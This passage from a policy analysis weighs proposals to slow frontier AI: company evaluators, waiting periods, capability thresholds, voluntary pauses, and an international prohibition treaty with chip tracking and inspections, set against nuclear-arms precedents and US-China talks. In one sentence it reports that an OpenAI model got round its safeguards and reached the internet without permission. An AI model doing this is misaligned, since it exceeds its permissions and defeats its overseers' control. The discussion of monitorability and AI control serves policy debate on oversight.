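| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block release or further training | Letting the non-profit METR assess its models and safety practices |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of employees, like the supervisors whom regulators place in banks | Working with its first evaluators |
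| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve the next one | Waiting 14 days |
| Thresholds | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching safeguards | Delaying its next model and pausing general releases |

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman would also rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. It resembles the promise Anthropic dropped, since keeping it requires no sacrifice until a company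 is able to break it.

### Evaluators and audits

Each of these measures has to change what a company gains by rushing. Evaluators inside a company mostly change what its rivals know. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace. Verification may be enough in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would race even if it could see the other holding back.

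Evaluators have also received less access than promised. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition has therefore weakened the measure that companies found easiest to accept.

Compulsory tests have more force, because a regulator who can block a model can take away the reward for rushing it, but it is hard to know when to block one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They warn that companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety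 framework for a Californian law and another for its own use.

This is a serious objection to any system that approves models one at a time. It has less force against tests for dangers that people can already recognise, such as help with cyberattacks.

### Waiting periods

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A company that finishes a stronger model would have to give people time to study it before using it to improve the next one. Safety and security work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.

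The effect of the wait depends on how long a company would otherwise take to build the next model. The effect is greatest if work on the next model cannot begin without the new one's help.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days | 97 days |

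A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle by half, but it would make a one-week cycle about fourteen times as long, so it matters most if AI begins to build its own successors in weeks. The wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, however capable the models became. The previous model could keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, each too slight to count as "significantly more capable", unless the agency added them up.

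Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits are too short, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is partly right. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that help had cut the time between models from twelve months to six, a 90-day wait would lengthen it to nine, and progress would still be a third faster than without the help. The wait would slow current progress somewhat, but it would restrain runaway progress far more.

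A waiting period also needs to apply to everyone. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, which Amodei says he may lengthen, but asked for 60 to 90 in law. The gap gives a rough idea of how much delay a company will accept while its rivals accept none. A law would put American companies under the same rule, but it wouldn't bind companies in other countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait were pure delay and no Chinese company observed one, two model generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a year's lead.

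### Thresholds

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes two ways to pace frontier AI development directly. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid companies to go beyond a certain capability threshold until they have suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers thresholds, which an agency would set.

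Thresholds could change companies' incentives more than the other measures. If every company has to stop at the same threshold until it can show that its safeguards work, the first to solve the safety problem is the first to move on. Companies would then have a commercial reason to put their best people on safety, but an equally strong reason to persuade the agency that they had solved the problem when they hadn't.

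The line also has to be measurable. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower figures. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Companies also train models to use tools and carry out long tasks after the models have learned to predict text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

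*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. That is a sensible place to start, because OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. But Altman and Brockman do not explain what government would do or what would happen to a company that crossed the threshold early, so it is so far another voluntary promise.

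### What the companies did alone

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the summer's incidents. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards.

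Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

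The companies gave up something real by pausing, since six weeks is half the lead over a rival three months behind. So Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone is too strong, at least for short pauses. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop and for how long, and neither had to persuade anyone else that it was safe to start again.

Their restraint does not seem to have spread far, either. Demis Hassabis had agreed with Amodei in September, by Parekh's account. Google, which owns his laboratory, then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have thought its safeguards were good enough, and releasing a model is not the same as training one, but these releases do not suggest a general slowdown.

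Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, and Reuters reported that the company was about to make an announcement about encryption.

### Competition law

A coordinated pause would address companies' fear of stopping alone, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which Vance also raised, might prevent it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes companies' fear that even co-operation on safety could attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what the law allows.

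Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company can still slow down alone and hope the others follow, which is roughly what happened in September. A statute would avoid the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another. Pacing therefore depends more on Congress than on the companies' goodwill, which explains why Amodei moved from a plan for the industry to a plan for legislation.

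### Do the leaders gain?

Critics say the leading companies want rules so that they can keep others out. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares these companies to drug companies that design an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay and added that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep the regulators in check.

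Amodei's outline exempts companies that are far from the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to pay for audits. The burden would fall on a challenger just as it caught up. Thresholds could help the challenger close the gap while the leaders waited to be allowed past them. A waiting period would do more to preserve the companies' current ranking, because it would delay everyone by the same amount. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, also thinks that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

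Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. After it leaked, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law and that complying with federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

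If Bullock is right, the bigger danger is that Anthropic will praise strict rules while lobbying for weak ones, not that it will get strict rules that crush its competitors. He proposes an easy test, which is to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would want a pause if competition were not a problem. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks careful companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns the race, so thezvi asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, even a well-verified agreement with China would not persuade him to support a pause.

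### A turning point, a gesture or a fantasy

In September some journalists presented the slowdown as a real change. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, for Axios, that "Saturday may go down as the day AI changed". Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, was less sure and asked whether it was a turning point when other forces were still pushing for speed. ABC News (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, treated the agreement as genuine but warned in the headline that putting it into practice would be harder.

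Others asked what the companies stood to gain. An article from The Conversation, published by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), asked in its headline whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had already discussed Anthropic's June proposal alongside its plans to sell shares, and mentioned the old accusation of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerous.

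It is fair to question a company's motives when it asks people to trust its promises. Motives matter less for a law, which would bind Anthropic whether or not Amodei was sincere. A reader who learns only that the executives may be acting in bad faith could easily dismiss a rule that would restrain them.

After the November essays, commentators disagreed about whether the idea had support. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The Business Times thought a safety law had become more likely because Democrats had won heavily in the midterm elections and the public was increasingly worried. Both could be right, since Congress can pass a bill that the industry dislikes. The administration still held that America could not pause because China would not.

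The most fatalistic version, in an extract that Live Science published in 2026, is that such measures "will obviously never happen". These examples are too few to show which view was most common. But "obviously" is wrong, because two leading companies held back some of their most important work for weeks at a time that autumn, at some cost. Nobody had yet made all the companies stop together, and by early December Congress had not passed the law that might do so.

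## Treaties and prohibition as ways out

A law passed in the United States or China would not bind the other country's companies, so anyone who thinks the race between countries is the danger needs an agreement between governments. By late 2026, campaigners had published a one-sentence demand for a ban, researchers had drafted a treaty to put one into effect, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up something like a hotline.

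### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls in a single sentence for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to support it strongly.

The second condition goes further than most safety proposals, because the public could still refuse a superintelligence that scientists knew how to control. The words "not lifted before" also mean that nobody would have to lift the ban once both conditions were met. But the sentence doesn't specify who would impose the ban, what counts as developing superintelligence, who would decide that scientists agree, or which country's public has to consent.

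An introductory note reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* explains that the statement was kept short to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that others know it. That could help in a trust dilemma, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to. But most of the people who signed were not the ones racing.

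The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists AI pioneers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It also lists people who seldom agree, such as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories may not all have meant the same thing by signing. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

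The institute published an American poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark concluded from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that, because the 95% includes people with no opinion and could include people who want the United States to race under some rules. The 64% is the better measure of support for the proposal.

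### A treaty in six steps

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what a prohibition would involve. They work at MIRI, the California institute that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So their agreement starts with those two countries and tries to bring in all the others.

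1. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which other powerful states may join later. It acts only by consensus. A technical body coordinates the monitoring and can change the limits for thirty days in an emergency, but either government can veto its decisions.
2. Members ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10²⁴ is a trillion trillion.) Developers have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, get approval, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using existing models, but nobody may train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP.
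3. Members find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. They also track new chips from the few factories that make them.
4. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors have constant physical access until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips themselves.
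5. Members restrict research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so officials can interview them and protect those who report violations.
6. States outside the agreement get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. If one tries to build superintelligence anyway, members start with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

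The cap would stop companies from repeating training runs they had already finished by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the cap allows, and training OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much.

Scher and colleagues dislike the restrictions on research, but they think a cap on computing would fail without them. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap four years from now would produce a model that would take 81 times as much computing to train today. Eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers, and inspectors could not monitor them all.

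The sixth step brings back deterrence by sabotage. Under the treaty, though, a state would threaten sabotage to enforce a published rule, with a procedure for settling disputes first, instead of acting on its own suspicions, so a mistaken attack would be less likely. But attacking the data centres of a nuclear power that refuses to join would be no safer.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their plan was technically good enough if governments adopted it at once. They also warned that once somebody has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection. A year later, METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic. That falls short of automated research, but it suggests that a treaty negotiated now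 would need to cover more than their draft does.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Verification is easiest for things that are large, rare and hot. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, either in one place or closely linked, and a building full of them uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat.

| What inspectors look for | How easily they can find it |
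|---|---|
| Large data centres | Easily. Satellites can photograph the buildings and detect their heat. |
| Electricity use | Easily at scale. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, before cooling. |
| New advanced chips | Fairly easily, because few factories can make them and most of those are in Taiwan. |
| Chips already sold | With difficulty, because owners may have moved or resold them. |
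| What a chip is computing | Only with physical access, or with monitoring devices that are still at an early stage. |
| Small training runs | Hardly at all. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as a few kitchen ovens. |
| New algorithms | Only through the people who know them. |

The row about what a chip is computing is the most awkward. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, sixteen chips, the most anyone could own without inspection, would have to run continuously for two years to reach the cap, so small owners are of little concern. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours, so it could switch from serving ordinary customers to breaking the treaty within a day.

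Governments have dealt with this kind of problem before by banning only what they could see. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections a year each country would allow on its territory. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside. Both went on testing underground for decades. A treaty that capped only giant training runs could similarly lead companies to put their effort into algorithms instead.

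IPG-Journal's German-language essay *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") is more hopeful. Sceptics say that algorithms and data cannot be inspected because they have no physical form, but the essay argues that nobody fully inspected nuclear arsenals either. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side opened only part of its arsenal, and the two built enough confidence through decades of talks. For AI, the essay argues, governments would need to hand over only the models most likely to be dangerous.

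This works better for AI weapons, the essay's subject, than for superintelligence. As Aschenbrenner objected, hiding a few warheads gains a country little, while a short secret lead in AI could be decisive. A country with such a lead would be unlikely to submit the model behind it for testing.

### A treaty that worked and one that did not

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best case for inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 while inspecting each other's work. For thirteen years American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden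 cruise missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in what looked like civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials were suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn how big the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

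The comparison is imperfect because the convention shows what happens without inspection, rather than what happens when inspection fails. Iraq is a better example of failure. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while it worked on enriching uranium at undeclared ones. That is a good reason to want inspections on demand at sites the host has not declared. The MIRI draft includes them, but it also gives each power a veto in the Council that approves them. If China could use its veto to keep inspectors out of a Chinese site, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

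AI resembles both cases. Advanced chips are like missiles, because they come out of a few known factories and an inspector can count them. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and harmless work looks much the same as dangerous work. Pasechnik's defection suggests that people may be the best source of evidence about research, and the draft's protection for whistleblowers relies on this. But the Soviet programme had been running for well over a decade before he left, and violations of an AI treaty would probably have to be found sooner.

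### Where the talks stand

The two governments are discussing something much smaller. They held their first AI talks under the arrangements for trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and the two sides published accounts that only partly overlap.

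When Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, neither government's aim was to slow AI down. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese account kept the old term. A few days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express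 Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

War on the Rocks says the arrangement is not arms control, because it has no enforcement or verification and would restrain neither country. It compares the talks with the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that made rivals slightly more transparent to each other.

The incident channel is the most concrete part. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger an alert. For the channel to work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert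 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though he wanted no illusions about their differences.

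Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would check that the other complied, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

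Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of a group of American and Chinese experts who made proposals on military AI, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* explains that without one, the United States and China could both claim to have such control while leaving very different amounts of decision-making to machines. Neither government has adopted the group's proposals. Requiring a person to approve missile strikes would lower the risk of an accidental war but do nothing about an AI system that escapes from a company's laboratory.

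The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected the presidents to meet again in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

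He may be right about these two leaders, but Scher and colleagues also want to begin with confidence-building and transparency and add the restrictions later. Requiring companies in each country to report serious incidents to their government would give officials some of the machinery that a stricter agreement needs. If one government admitted to the other that it had briefly lost control of a system, that might also do more than any speech to convince the other that the danger was real. It is unclear whether either government would admit this, since doing so would reveal both a weakness and a capability.

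### Harder than the nuclear treaties?

The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported one expert's view that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026)). There are good reasons for that view. Private companies own the leading AI systems and make money from them every day, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to the governments negotiating the treaties, which could give up missiles without shutting down a popular product.

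An AI treaty might also have to succeed more completely than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The treaty still counts as a success. But Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement they propose would be about as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so by their standard even one failure would be too many.

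The longer a halt lasts, the more likely it is that a secret project will evade it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there were a 2% chance of a secret project getting past the inspectors and finishing. The chance of at least one success would be 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. A treaty meant to last for decades has to be very hard to evade. But a treaty that broke down after twenty years would still have given researchers twenty more years to learn how to control the systems that came next, and it may be better to judge the treaty by the time it gained.

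The comparison with nuclear weapons has also drawn replies. Most advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan, so they are easier to track than uranium, which many countries mine. Superintelligence also doesn't exist yet, so no country would have to give one up. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army depended on them, and the MIRI draft cites that ban as a precedent. Those lasers were easy to give up, though, because no general thought they would let him dominate the world. Enemies can also reach detailed agreements, but the process can be slow. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

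The IPG-Journal essay blames a lack of political will more than technical obstacles, and Scher and colleagues admit that the will does not exist. The political and technical problems are hard to separate, because how much inspection a treaty needs depends on whether either government thinks it could control an AI it built by cheating. If either does, even very good inspections might not be enough. If neither does, modest inspections would be enough, and an AI treaty would be easier than the nuclear treaties, because a country that cheated on those got a weapon it could use.

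Critics also worry that tracking chips and questioning researchers would give governments new tools of repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument should carry weight with someone who expects companies to solve the control problem, but it is weaker coming from MIRI, which expects them to fail and leave nobody in control of the superintelligence. MIRI would do better to reply that surveillance is preferable to extinction.

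### The demand and the mechanism in the news

Reports of the 2025 statement mostly conveyed the demand. TPUSA, the website of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, quoted the whole sentence with both conditions and mentioned the famous signatories and the total of more than 29,000 signatures. It described the proposal as a "global halt", although the statement never mentions countries. The American public radio programme The World ran the headline *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* and opened with the laureates and celebrities. The presenter, Marco Werman, named Barack Obama as a signatory, apparently confusing him with Rice.

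When Werman asked whether regulation was still possible, Tegmark cited human cloning, which could have been very profitable but which people found disgusting and eventually banned. The example is a fair reply to the claim that profitable technologies always get built, but it does not explain how a ban on superintelligence would work. Countries mostly banned cloning through their own laws, and none feared that a rival could use cloning to conquer it.

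The journalists are only partly to blame, because the statement contains no mechanism for them to report and MIRI published its draft a month later. People who want a fuller discussion have had to seek it out. In May 2026 Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, appeared on Spencer Greenberg's podcast in an episode called *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), whose description mentions training thresholds, chip tracking, inspections and a deal between the United States and China.

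Reporters asked more practical questions about the diplomacy. EconoTimes asked who would answer the hotline, TechRadar how anyone would monitor the military agreement, and VOA what sort of accident would count. A prohibition raises the same questions, but coverage of the statement hardly addressed them. With so few examples, the contrast may be chance, but it makes some sense, because reporters treat an agreement between presidents as something that might happen and an open letter as an opinion.

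Trump's renaming of AI has made it harder to explain what a ban would cover. VOA's report on Shenzhen uses "SI" for AI in general and then quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to "ban artificial superintelligence", which a reader could easily mistake for a call to ban chatbots.
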